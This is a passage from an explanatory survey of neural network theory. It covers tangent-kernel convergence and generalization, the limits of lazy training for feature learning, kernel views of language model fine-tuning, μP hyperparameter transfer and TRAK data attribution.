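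Theorists soon lowered these numbers. In *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, Kawaguchi and Huang (2019) proved a result that requires the number of parameters to grow only in proportion to $n$, and showed that this is the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor. The condition in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (2022) is mild enough for datasets the size of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

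Network size is therefore no longer the main objection to proofs based on the tangent kernel. They still typically assume that the weights barely move and the learning rate is very small, usually inversely proportional to the width. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) drops these assumptions and allows some layers to be narrow. But it proves only that training gets close to a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be a global minimum.

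### Which patterns a network learns first

The solution for $f_t$ also predicts the order in which a network learns. Each eigenvector of $\mathbf K$ is a pattern of outputs across the training examples, and the error along pattern $i$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. For common kernels, these patterns are smooth, while those with small eigenvalues vary rapidly from one input to the next.

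For 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the kernel's three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue was almost constant across the digits, so a very wide network should learn the average label about 42 times as fast as the next pattern. They also trained networks on a target that differed from the initial output only along the second pattern. The theory predicts that the output moves straight towards this target, and wider networks deviated less from the predicted path. Networks of width 100 learned faster than predicted, probably because their kernels grew during training.

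This gives a reason for early stopping (ending training before the fit is perfect), because the patterns still unlearned have small eigenvalues and are often mostly noise. The result also shows why the guarantee of $e^{-\lambda_0 t}$ is pessimistic, because it covers the case where all of the error lies in the slowest pattern. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) proposes a better estimate that accounts for how the labels line up with the kernel.

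### Predicting test error

The eigenvalues also determine how many examples it takes to learn a pattern. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) uses methods from statistical physics to derive a formula for the average test error of kernel regression. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler derivation and a version of the formula that is easier to interpret.

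Here the patterns are functions $\phi_i$ on all possible inputs, and we write the function to be learned as $\sum_i v_i\phi_i$. Each pattern has a "learnability" between 0 (not learned at all) and 1 (learned perfectly):

$$\mathcal L_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}.$$

Without a ridge, $\kappa$ is the number that makes the learnabilities add up to $n$. If the labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error on new, equally noisy examples is approximately

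$$\frac{n}{n-\sum_i\mathcal L_i^2}\Big(\sum_i(1-\mathcal L_i)^2v_i^2+\sigma^2\Big).$$

Suppose a kernel has 40 patterns, of which 10 have an eigenvalue of 9, 20 have an eigenvalue of 1 and 10 have an eigenvalue of $1/9$. With 20 noiseless training examples, $\kappa$ is 1 and the learnabilities of the three groups are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If the target is a pattern from the first group, the test error is about 3% of the error from always predicting 0. It is 74% for the second group and 238% for the third, where the trained model does worse than always predicting 0.

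Simon, Dickens and colleagues proved that the learnabilities add up to exactly $n$ for every kernel without a ridge. A kernel that makes some patterns easier to learn must therefore make others harder. It suits a task only if the target consists mainly of patterns with large eigenvalues. This match between kernel and task is the kind of fact about the data that Gastpar and colleagues asked for.

Canatar and colleagues tested their formula on two MNIST tasks, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s, using the tangent kernel of a two-layer network. The eigenvalues were very similar for both tasks, but more of the 0-versus-1 target lay in the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, and test error on that task fell faster as they added examples. The predicted curves closely matched the measured ones, and the formula worked equally well for a Gaussian kernel on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The formula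 is a considerable improvement on the generalization bounds, most of which were far above the measured error.

To make this prediction, however, Canatar and colleagues calculated the patterns and the target from the full labelled dataset. Anyone with that many labels could measure the error directly, so the formula is more useful for explaining why one task needs more data than another. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) partly removes this limitation. For a common family of kernels, it approximates the eigenvalues and patterns using only the means and covariances of the inputs.

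These experiments also tested kernel regression, so their success applies to a neural network only if the network is lazy. Simon, Dickens and colleagues did check their budget on wide networks, with ten points on a circle as the only possible inputs, and the learnabilities again added up to approximately $n$. Simon and colleagues warn in their 2026 overview that linearized models often overestimate how much data ordinary networks need, because such models cannot learn features.

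### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning may fit the theory better than training from scratch does. A pretrained language model can already do much of what a new task requires, so its weights may not have to move far. We can compute the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights just as we do at random ones.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tried this with RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters, on 14 language tasks. They used only 16 or 64 training examples per class and turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank question. For a film review, for instance, the model might complete "It was" with either "great" or "terrible". These are some of their average accuracies with 64 examples per class:

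| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| News topic (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Does one sentence imply another? (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

Kernel regression performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. This alone does not prove that fine-tuning is nearly linear, because the two methods could reach similar accuracy in different ways. Malladi and colleagues therefore also tested directly whether the linear approximation held and whether the kernel stayed roughly constant. Eight tasks passed consistently, but the hand-set thresholds were generous. The linear model had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and the kernel's entries could change by up to 200% on average. For some of these tasks, it would be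 fairer to describe fine-tuning as partly linear.

The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal. On some tasks, the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning was about 3 percentage points with a prompt and up to 16 without one. The prompt for TREC, one of the failures, was just a colon. This fits a theorem in the same paper, which shows that if an infinitely wide pretrained model could already solve the prompted task perfectly, fine-tuning needs only a small change and follows the kernel.

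The kernel may also explain why LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to low-rank updates of the weight matrices, works. LoRA in effect applies a random projection to the gradients, and such projections approximately preserve inner products if they keep enough dimensions. The tangent kernel consists of these inner products, so it stays about the same. Training then proceeds much as it would in full fine-tuning, provided that full fine-tuning is nearly linear.

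In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) agree that fine-tuning is not always linear. They tried to make it more linear by penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA on SST-2, a moderate penalty narrowed the gap between the model's outputs and the linear approximation by 17%, while accuracy stayed about the same (91.2% instead of 91.6%). A penalty five times as strong narrowed the gap by 39% but lowered accuracy to 89.3%, and weak penalties widened the gap. These results do not fully support the claim in the title.

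They also used the kernel to predict how well fine-tuning would work. They computed the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, with a small constant added to each, on 32 examples. For one choice of layers, this ratio ranked four datasets correctly by difficulty. It was less helpful for deciding which parameters to train. On Yelp reviews, the ratio ranged from 39 to 4,167 depending on the choice of parameters, but accuracy stayed between 88.20% and 88.24%.

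There is still little evidence for larger models. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that this kind of analysis is not straightforward to extend to large language models. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland tested a weaker condition and found that the *relative* influence of training examples on other inputs stays roughly stable during fine-tuning, even if the kernel itself changes. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) uses the lazy approximation to study fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, and reports a supporting experiment on LLaMA-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

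Even when fine-tuning is nearly linear, the kernel depends on features that the model learned during pretraining. A randomly initialized network has no such features, and it cannot learn them in the lazy regime.

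## Why does the tangent kernel miss feature learning, and how much does that cost?

A hidden layer turns each input into a list of numbers, one per unit, called features. In an ordinary image classifier, the features come to reflect edges, textures and eventually whole objects during training. In the infinite-width limit behind the tangent kernel, training changes the network's output but leaves the features as the random starting weights made them.

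### Tiny changes that add up

Take a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{r=1}^n v_r\,\phi(u_r x),$$

where $\phi$ is an increasing nonlinear function and the weights $u_r$ and $v_r$ start at random values of roughly size 1. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, follow one training step through such a network. The gradient for $u_r$ contains the factor $v_r/\sqrt n$, so the step changes each feature by only about $1/\sqrt n$. That is 0.01 for 10,000 units and 0.001 for a million.

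The change in the output is the sum of these small changes, each multiplied by $v_r/\sqrt n$. The change in unit $r$ is also proportional to $v_r/\sqrt n$, so its contribution to the output is proportional to $v_r^2/n$. Because $v_r$ is squared, the contributions all have the same sign and don't cancel, so $n$ contributions of size $1/n$ add up to a change that doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. But the similarity between two inputs' features, averaged over all units, changes by only about $1/\sqrt n$, which vanishes as the network grows.

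Whether an infinitely wide network can learn features depends on how its starting weights and learning rates scale with width. Yang and Hu studied a family of these scaling rules and proved that any rule in it that keeps training stable and changes the network's output leads either to feature learning or to a fixed kernel, but not both.

### The scale of the output

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, traced laziness to the scale of a model's output. A model with just two parameters is enough to show the effect:

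$$f(x) = \alpha(ab-1)x.$$

The parameters $a$ and $b$ both start at 1, so the output starts at zero for any $\alpha$. Suppose the slope that fits the training data is 3. The tangent kernel is $\alpha^2(a^2+b^2)\,xx'$. Throughout training, $a$ and $b$ stay equal because their gradients are equal.

- With $\alpha=1$, training has to raise $ab$ to 4. Both parameters double, $a^2+b^2$ goes from 2 to 8, and the kernel ends up four times as large.
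- With $\alpha=100$, it is enough to raise $ab$ to 1.03. The parameters move to about 1.015, $a^2+b^2$ goes from 2 to 2.06, and the kernel grows by only 3%.

If we did not subtract 1, the second model would start with a slope of 100, and training would have to shrink $ab$ from 1 to 0.03, which would change the kernel greatly. Chizat and colleagues proved that essentially any smooth model becomes lazy for large $\alpha$ if its output starts at zero. In ReLU networks, larger starting weights have the same effect as a larger $\alpha$.

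They tested how lazy training affects generalization. A fixed random "teacher" network with three hidden units labelled 1,000 random inputs in 100 dimensions, and a "student" network with 50 hidden units learned from these examples. The student's test error rose with the size of its starting weights, then levelled off at the error of the linear approximation.

In a two-dimensional version, the student's units turned towards the three directions the teacher used when the initial weights were small, but hardly moved when the initial weights were large. The student fitted the training data almost perfectly in both cases, but it learned the teacher's features only when it started with small weights.

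### The cost on images

Chizat and colleagues also trained widened versions of two standard image networks on CIFAR-10, both normally and lazily, with $\alpha$ set to ten million for the lazy runs. VGG-11's test accuracy fell from 89.7% with normal training to 61.7% with lazy training, and the ResNet's fell from 91.0% to 56.7%.

These drops exaggerate the cost of a fixed kernel. The lazy networks got only 61.0% and 55.0% of their *training* images right, because some eigenvalues of the kernel were so small that training hardly progressed along those patterns. Solving the kernel regression exactly avoids this problem. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, did so for infinitely wide networks on CIFAR-10, which took about 1,200 GPU-hours for the most expensive kernels. They compared the results with ordinary networks of the same design:

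| Design | Network, basic training | Network, tuned training | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2% | 55.4% | 58.3% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 60.7% | 77.5% | 66.8% |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 80.6% | 82.4% | 77.0% |

"Tuned" means trained with weight decay, a larger learning rate and early stopping. Pooling averages the features over all positions in the image before the last layer.

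The kernel was more accurate than the fully connected network even after tuning. Averaging the outputs of 64 such networks closed the gap, so the single networks' lower accuracy came mostly from their random starting weights. With pooling, the network was a few points more accurate than the kernel. But a preprocessing step that reduces the correlations between pixels raised the kernel's accuracy to 83.2%, within one or two points of networks given the same preprocessed images. On a dataset of this size, a fixed kernel can lose surprisingly little accuracy.

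Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, object that a comparison at one dataset size can mislead, because the ranking may flip with more data. They measured how fast test error falls as the number of training examples $n$ grows. The error falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$, so a larger $\beta$ means faster improvement. They used two tasks with hundreds of thousands of images, telling dogs from horses in synthetic pictures resembling CIFAR-10 and deciding whether a digit in a photograph of a house number is odd or even.

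| Exponent $\beta$ | Dog or horse | Odd or even |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 0.28 |
| Kernel of the infinitely wide network | 0.213 | 0.22 |
| Kernel of the actual network before training | 0.185 | 0.19 |

To halve its error on the first task, the network needs roughly 10 times as much data, the infinite-width kernel 26 times as much, and the network's starting kernel 42 times as much. The gap therefore keeps growing as data are added, so a near-tie on 45,000 images is weak evidence that the kernels would keep up on larger datasets.

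Vyas and colleagues also made the networks wider while keeping the training set small. Test error first fell and then rose towards the error of the infinite-width kernel. The theory correctly predicts this convergence, but the networks worked best at widths where the theory doesn't apply.

For about the first 140 steps, less than half a pass through the data, the network and its linear approximation had similar test errors. After that the errors diverged, and the network's kernel improved steadily for most of the remaining training. A kernel taken from the finished network and fitted to the same examples did about as well as the network, which is good evidence that the change in the kernel accounts for the gap. However, kernels taken from networks trained on 16,000 or 64,000 images improved more slowly with further data than the network did, so no single improved kernel was enough to match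 it.

The network's advantage depended heavily on the learning rate. At a tenth of the normal rate, the network kept its advantage, with an exponent of 0.262, but at a thousandth, the exponent dropped to 0.204, slightly below the infinite-width kernel's. In a small artificial task, the network still outperformed both kernels at very low learning rates, so large steps may not fully explain the advantage.

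### A task that kernels provably learn slowly

On some artificial tasks, theorists can prove how large the gap is. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, consider inputs made of $d$ coin tosses, each recorded as $+1$ or $-1$. Only three of them affect the label, and the learner isn't told which three. If we call them $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, the label is

$$y = z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3.$$

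Any method that uses fixed features, including every fixed kernel, needs on the order of $d^3$ examples to learn this. A kernel chosen without knowing which inputs matter has to treat all triples of inputs alike. With 100 inputs there are 161,700 triples, and under the learnability budget from the previous section, their learnabilities can add up to no more than the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, each triple has a learnability of at most about 6%, so the kernel model misses nearly all of the $z_1z_2z_3$ term.

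A two-layer network that learns features needs only on the order of $d$ examples, because it can learn the terms one at a time:

1. The label is correlated with $z_1$ on its own, so gradient descent increases the weights on that input.
2. Once the hidden units respond to $z_1$, the term $z_1z_2$ produces a clear gradient for the weights on $z_2$.
3. Units that respond to both then make the third input easy to find in the same way.

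This doesn't work if the label is just $z_1z_2z_3$, because no single input or pair of inputs is correlated with the label, so there is no first step. Abbe and colleagues studied two-layer networks that use each example once, under a scaling that allows feature learning. They proved that order $d$ examples are not enough for this label. More generally, they showed that order $d$ examples are enough only if the label's terms can be arranged so that each adds at most one new input, and that this condition is also sufficient apart from rare exceptions.

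*Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) found a similar gap for smoother functions. Each input consists of $d$ normally distributed numbers, and the label is a polynomial of degree $p$ that depends on only $r$ directions in the input space. According to a lower bound by Ghorbani and colleagues, tangent-kernel methods need about $d^p$ examples. Damian and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can learn from about $d^2r + dr^p$. For 100 inputs, two relevant directions and degree 4, that is 100 million examples compared with 21,600, ignoring constants and logarithms.

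Their training procedure takes one large gradient step on the first layer, which turns the hidden units towards the relevant directions, and then trains only the output layer. The procedure works only if the polynomial's average curvature involves all $r$ directions. They give a heuristic argument that, without this condition, gradient descent would need at least about $d^{p/2}$ examples to learn some polynomials that depend on a single direction.

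The theorems prove that a fixed kernel can do far worse than a network, but they don't establish how often real data have this kind of hidden structure. In measurements on images, the gap appears much smaller, at least for datasets of ordinary size.

### Pretraining has no effect on a fixed kernel

Developers build today's language models by pretraining a network on a huge amount of text and then adapting it to particular tasks. Pretraining is useful only if it changes the network in a way that helps with the later tasks.

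The simplest form of transfer keeps the pretrained features and trains a new output layer on them. The result depends only on how similar the features of different inputs are. In the tangent-kernel limit, pretraining does not change these similarities, so it has no effect on the result. Yang and Hu proved that pretraining also has no effect if we fine-tune the whole network or replace the output layer with a new deep network. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, had pointed out a similar limitation of infinitely wide Bayesian networks, whose kernel is also fixed in advance.

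Yang and Hu illustrated this with Word2Vec, an early form of language pretraining that represents each word by a list of numbers. In the kernel limit, the lists for US cities and states were essentially random. In networks scaled to learn features, the lists for cities separated from those for states, more clearly in wider networks.

Transfer can reduce the number of examples needed to learn Damian and colleagues' polynomials. Once the first layer has found the relevant directions, learning a new polynomial in the same directions takes only about $r^p$ further examples, regardless of the number of inputs. In the example above, that is 16, again ignoring constants.

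Malladi and colleagues successfully described fine-tuning with a kernel, but that doesn't contradict any of this, because they computed the kernel after ordinary pretraining. We would still need another theory for pretraining. This is probably the most serious objection to the tangent kernel as a theory of modern AI, since most of the computation goes into pretraining.

### Are weak optimizers to blame?

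In *Infinite Width Models That Work*, Sernau (2024) disputes that missing feature learning explains the poor results of kernels. Sernau argues that an infinitely wide layer with random weights already contains every feature that training could produce. The output layer can give more weight to the useful ones and less to the rest, which has the same effect as changing the features. Sernau blames the optimizer for the poor results, because standard tangent kernels imitate plain gradient descent, whereas most engineers use methods such as Adam, which adds momentum and adapts step sizes.

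Sernau derived a kernel that imitates a variant of Adam and tested it as one of several replacements for the feedforward blocks in a six-layer language model, trained for 40,000 steps on web text. The standard kernel did worse than blocks whose first layer was frozen at its random starting values. Frozen blocks can't learn features either, so a lack of feature learning can't explain the gap between the two, which the Adam-like kernel closed.

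But the Adam-like kernel matched only the frozen blocks. Sernau leaves it to future work to test whether the kernel catches up with fully trained blocks at larger widths, so the experiment doesn't support the paper's subtitle, "Why Feature Learning Doesn't Matter as Much as You Think".

The theoretical argument also doesn't account for how much data is needed. An infinite layer may contain a useful feature, but training the output layer still has to pick it out from all the others. In the coin-toss task, the features for all 161,700 triples are available from the start, and picking out the right one is what takes so many examples. The Adam-like kernel still predicts by adding up similarities to training examples, so it should need many examples too.

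A weak optimizer doesn't explain the gaps on images either. Vyas and colleagues trained their networks and kernels with the same optimizer, including momentum. They also solved for the kernel's weights directly, with the best amount of regularization, and got worse test results. Lee and colleagues solved their kernel regressions exactly too. Sernau's explanation fits the lazy networks of Chizat and colleagues, which trained slowly, much better.

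### Strong features and good features

*Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing theories can't predict how well a network generalizes from how much its features change, because they measure the strength of feature learning rather than the quality of the features. The paper defines quality as the test error of the tangent kernel minus the test error of the network.

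On staircase functions like the one above, the network began to beat its kernel by orders of magnitude after about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, the network and its kernel improved at a similar rate up to about 10,000 examples. This fits the earlier results, where kernels did well on small image datasets and fell behind on larger ones.

Göring and colleagues applied Zhang and colleagues' random-label test to several measures of the strength of feature learning. One common measure is how much the tangent kernel changes during training. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, this measure didn't distinguish true labels from shuffled ones.

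On staircase functions, a difference in measured strength appeared once there were about 3,000 examples. Multiplying the network's output by 100, the kind of rescaling Chizat and colleagues used to make networks lazy, removed that difference but left test error about the same.

A second measure counts how many of the last layer's main patterns account for 95% of the network's output. The count is low when the network relies on a few features. It was also similar for true and shuffled labels. A third measure, of how much of a layer is dedicated to each feature, did show a sensible pattern in the first layer when there was enough data, but recognizing the pattern as sensible requires already knowing which inputs matter.

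Memorizing random labels evidently changes a network's features too, so feature learning alone doesn't explain why a network generalizes. This criticism applies to general-purpose measures of feature learning, but not to the proofs of Abbe and Damian and their colleagues, which connect particular features to test error. Those proofs start from a known target function, however, and nobody can write that function down for photographs or text. Göring and colleagues' own measure of quality requires training the network and measuring its test error first.

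## What practical tools came from studying very wide networks?

In 2018, several groups of theorists divided the output of a two-layer network by its width $n$ instead of by $\sqrt n$, and found an infinite-width limit in which the network's features change during training, so it doesn't behave like a fixed kernel. Work on this limit led to a method that developers now use to train large language models.

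### Dividing by the width

With the new factor, the network from the previous section becomes

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^n v_r\,\phi(u_r x).$$

The gradient for $u_r$ now contains the factor $v_r/n$, so we have to multiply the learning rate by $n$ to make progress. A training step then changes each feature by an amount that doesn't depend on the width, whereas in the kernel limit the change shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The output starts close to zero, at about $1/\sqrt n$, because the $n$ random terms have mixed signs and add up to only about $\sqrt n$ before we divide by $n$.

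*A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) compares the hidden units to the particles of a gas, which physicists describe by its density instead of following each particle. The paper proves that stochastic gradient descent on a wide two-layer network closely follows an equation for the density of the units' parameters, if the steps are small and training uses each example only once. Physicists call this kind of description a mean-field theory, because each unit responds only to the average effect of all the others.

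To check the equation, they trained a network with 800 hidden units to tell apart two clouds of points with the same centre but different spreads. The distribution of the trained weights closely matched the prediction. The number of units doesn't appear in the equation, so beyond a certain width, adding units doesn't increase the number of examples the network needs. This is one reason extra parameters may do no harm, at least in the simple problems they studied.

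These results covered only two-layer networks. Meanwhile, a team at Google Brain had been studying how signals travel forwards and backwards through untrained deep networks. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* describes their main tool, a layer-by-layer calculation of the variances and covariances of the inputs to each layer's units. The calculation works because these inputs follow a normal distribution in a very wide network with random weights.

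Greg Yang extended this approach to training. His Tensor Programs technique represents the whole training run as a sequence of matrix multiplications and functions that act on each unit separately. In a wide layer, the units behave roughly like independent draws from one distribution, and a theorem describes how each operation changes that distribution. Yang and Hu used the technique to calculate infinite-width limits for networks of any depth. They also looked for the scaling rule that lets every layer learn as much as possible without the network's outputs growing out of control, and named it the maximal update parameterization, or μP.

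### The rules of μP

Engineers usually initialize hidden and output weights with a variance of $1/n$ and use the same learning rate for every layer. μP changes several of these settings. The table shows how each setting scales with width, but engineers still have to choose the constant multipliers.

| | Input weights | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial variance | constant | $1/n$ | $1/n^2$ (usually $1/n$) |
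| Learning rate, gradient descent | $n$ (usually constant) | constant | $1/n$ (usually constant) |
| Learning rate, Adam | constant | $1/n$ (usually constant) | $1/n$ (usually constant) |

In a language model, the input weights are the embeddings, which store a list of numbers for each token. μP also changes the attention layers in transformers, the usual design for language models. These layers compare tokens by taking inner products of lists of $d$ numbers, and μP divides the inner products by $d$ instead of the usual $\sqrt d$.

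Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, worked out the rules for Adam and explained the idea with a tiny linear network, $f(x)=\sum_r v_r u_r x$. In the standard set-up, each $u_r$ has a typical size of 1 and each $v_r$ a typical size of $1/\sqrt n$. One step with a learning rate of 1 adds $\theta u_r$ to $v_r$ and $\theta v_r$ to $u_r$, where $\theta$ depends on the training example and its error. The slope of the function becomes

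$$\sum_r v_r u_r + \theta\sum_r u_r^2 + \theta\sum_r v_r^2 + \theta^2\sum_r u_r v_r.$$

The second term is about $\theta n$, so with 10,000 units a single step throws the output off by thousands.

Dividing the learning rate by $n$ reduces this term to $\theta$. But each $u_r$ then changes by only $\theta v_r/n$, which is about a millionth of $\theta$ for 10,000 units, so the input layer learns almost nothing.

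μP makes each $v_r$ start at a size of about $1/n$, with a learning rate of $1/n$ for the output weights and $n$ for the input weights. The second and third terms become $\frac{\theta}{n}\sum_r u_r^2$ and $\theta n\sum_r v_r^2$, and both are about $\theta$. The other terms vanish as the network grows, so the slope after one step is about $2\theta$ at any large width. Each $u_r$ moves by roughly $\theta$, and each $v_r$ by roughly $\theta/n$, which is large enough to matter next to its starting size. Both layers therefore learn.

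### Tuning a small model instead of a large one

The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that engineers choose before training. They usually find a good value by trial and error, which is very expensive if each trial means training a model with billions of parameters. Yang and colleagues reasoned that if μP makes training similar at every width, engineers could tune a narrow model and copy its settings to a wide one.

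The first test used fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. With the standard rules, the best learning rate changed by about a factor of 10 between widths of 256 and 8,192. With μP, the best learning rate for a width of 128 was also the best for 8,192.

On a German–English translation task, tuning a quarter-width model and copying its settings to the full model with μP gave a median translation score of 35.33, compared with 35.00 for tuning the full model directly. Both methods had the same computing budget, enough for 64 trials at quarter width or 5 at full width. Copying the settings without μP made training diverge.

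The largest test used the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Yang and colleagues shrank its width from 4,096 to 256, which left about 40 million parameters, and searched for good settings on the small model. The search cost 7% as much as training the large model once. They then trained the large model with these settings and compared it with the published GPT-3 results:

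| Test | μP, 6.7 billion | GPT-3, 6.7 billion | GPT-3, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, no examples in the prompt | 73.5% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| LAMBADA, several examples | 74.7% | 79.1% | 81.3% |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 72.0% | 67.4% | 70.9% |
| HellaSwag, several examples | 72.4% | 67.3% | 71.3% |

In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag it picks the most plausible continuation. Across their full set of tests, Yang and colleagues judged the new model comparable to the GPT-3 model with twice as many parameters.

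It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from better settings. The new model used relative attention, which tracks the distances between tokens, and the original GPT-3 did not. Yang and colleagues retrained the original as a control but mistakenly left out relative attention again. They also had to train the μP model at 32-bit precision because it kept diverging, while the control used 16-bit. The small amount of compute used by the search is better evidence for the method, since even one extra training run of the full model would have taken about 14 times as much.

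Some settings did not transfer. The right amount of dropout or weight decay depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model, so Yang and colleagues did not expect μP to transfer them. The best scale for the initial weights also changed with depth.

### How developers use it

*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several language models with published training recipes that used variants of μP, including models from Cohere and the Falcon team. The evidence for other commercial models is less direct. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, and configuration files suggest that xAI used μP for Grok-2. OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites the 2022 μP paper, which had OpenAI co-authors.

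*Tensor Programs IVb* (Yang and Littwin, 2023) extended the theory to Adam and similar optimizers and to a very broad range of network designs. Other researchers have added rules for depth. In residual networks, each layer adds its output to a running total, so deeper networks need smaller contributions from each layer. Simon and colleagues report that scaling these contributions by $1/\text{depth}$ or by $1/\sqrt{\text{depth}}$ gives different limits, and that it is not yet clear which matters more. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) describes experiments with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks.

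The published evidence covers models that are fairly small by current standards. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) cites tests on ordinary transformers up to 6.7 billion parameters and a later study up to 10 billion. Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, notes that other researchers have had mixed results with language models and image-generating diffusion models. Developers can instead measure the best learning rate at several small sizes and fit a formula to predict it at larger ones, as DeepSeek did for its first large language models.

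### Why do the settings transfer?

Yang and colleagues pointed out a puzzle in their own results. Copying the best learning rate from a small network to a large one works only if that rate nearly stops changing at a small width, yet the loss must keep improving with width for the large network to be worth training.

*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) compares how quickly the best possible loss and the best learning rate converge as width grows. Suppose that at width $n$ the best loss is within about $n^{-\alpha}$ of its limit and the best learning rate is within about $n^{-\beta}$ of its own. The loss is flat around the best learning rate, so a small error in the learning rate raises the loss by only roughly the square of that error, or $n^{-2\beta}$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, making the network 100 times as wide cuts the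 remaining loss gap by a factor of 10 and the extra loss from a slightly wrong learning rate by a factor of 100. Transfer can therefore work well while the loss is still improving with width. This argument doesn't explain why $\beta$ should be large enough in real networks. Hayou proved that learning rates transfer in deep linear networks, and Simon and colleagues cite evidence that the best settings depend largely on a few statistics that stabilize quickly as width grows.

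#### The role of weight decay

Kosson and colleagues found that one of μP's main assumptions soon fails in practice. At the start of training, an update to a layer lines up with the layer's inputs, so it changes the output far more than a random update of the same size would. This advantage grows as $\sqrt n$, and μP compensates by making updates smaller, relative to the weights, in wider networks. But when Kosson and colleagues trained LLaMA-style language models, the advantage quickly disappeared at every width, and μP's updates were then too small for the wider networks.

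Learning rates still transferred well with the right kind of weight decay. At each step, weight decay multiplies the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. The weights eventually settle at a size where this shrinkage balances the growth from updates. The size of each update relative to the weights is then proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$. If a network is 16 times as wide, μP divides $\eta$ by 16, which makes these relative updates a quarter as large. Engineers who get good transfer also multiply $\lambda$ by 16, which keeps $\eta\lambda$ and the relative updates the same.

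Weight decay therefore cancels μP's rule for most of the training run. μP still gives wide networks a gentler start, much like warm-up, the common practice of starting with a low learning rate and raising it gradually. Kosson and colleagues reproduced most of μP's benefit with a stronger warm-up.

#### The role of the embeddings

In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) identified four differences between μP and a standard set-up for language models trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. They tested all 16 combinations of these differences on models with up to about a billion parameters.

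The study's standard set-up divides the learning rate by the width $n$ in every layer. Hidden layers need this because each unit sums $n$ inputs, so many small changes can add up to a large one. Embeddings don't, because the model looks up each token's vector instead of summing over inputs. In the standard set-up, the embeddings learned too slowly and training became unstable. Giving only the embeddings a learning rate that doesn't shrink with width made the standard set-up match μP on all three measures of how well learning rates transfer.

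Yang and colleagues had warned in 2022 that lowering the overall learning rate would leave the embeddings of wide models almost untrained. The new result supports that part of the theory but suggests that engineers can do without most of the other rules. Kalra and Barkeshli trained each configuration only once, on a single dataset, so the result needs testing elsewhere.

### Tracing a prediction back to the training data

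The tangent kernel also led to tools for data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's output. Simon and colleagues count this among the practical uses of theory and cite TRAK, a 2023 method by Park and others.

The calculation is simple for kernel regression. In the earlier example with two training points, the prediction for a new input was 0.8. If we remove the point labeled 1 and refit the model, the prediction drops to 0. If we remove the point labeled 0 instead, it stays at 0.8.

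TRAK estimates how a network's output would change without a given training example. Retraining a large network once for every example would take far too much computation, so TRAK treats the trained network as a linear function of its parameters. It computes the gradient of the output for each training example, compresses these gradients with a random projection, and uses them to make the estimate. It averages the estimates over several trained networks to reduce noise.

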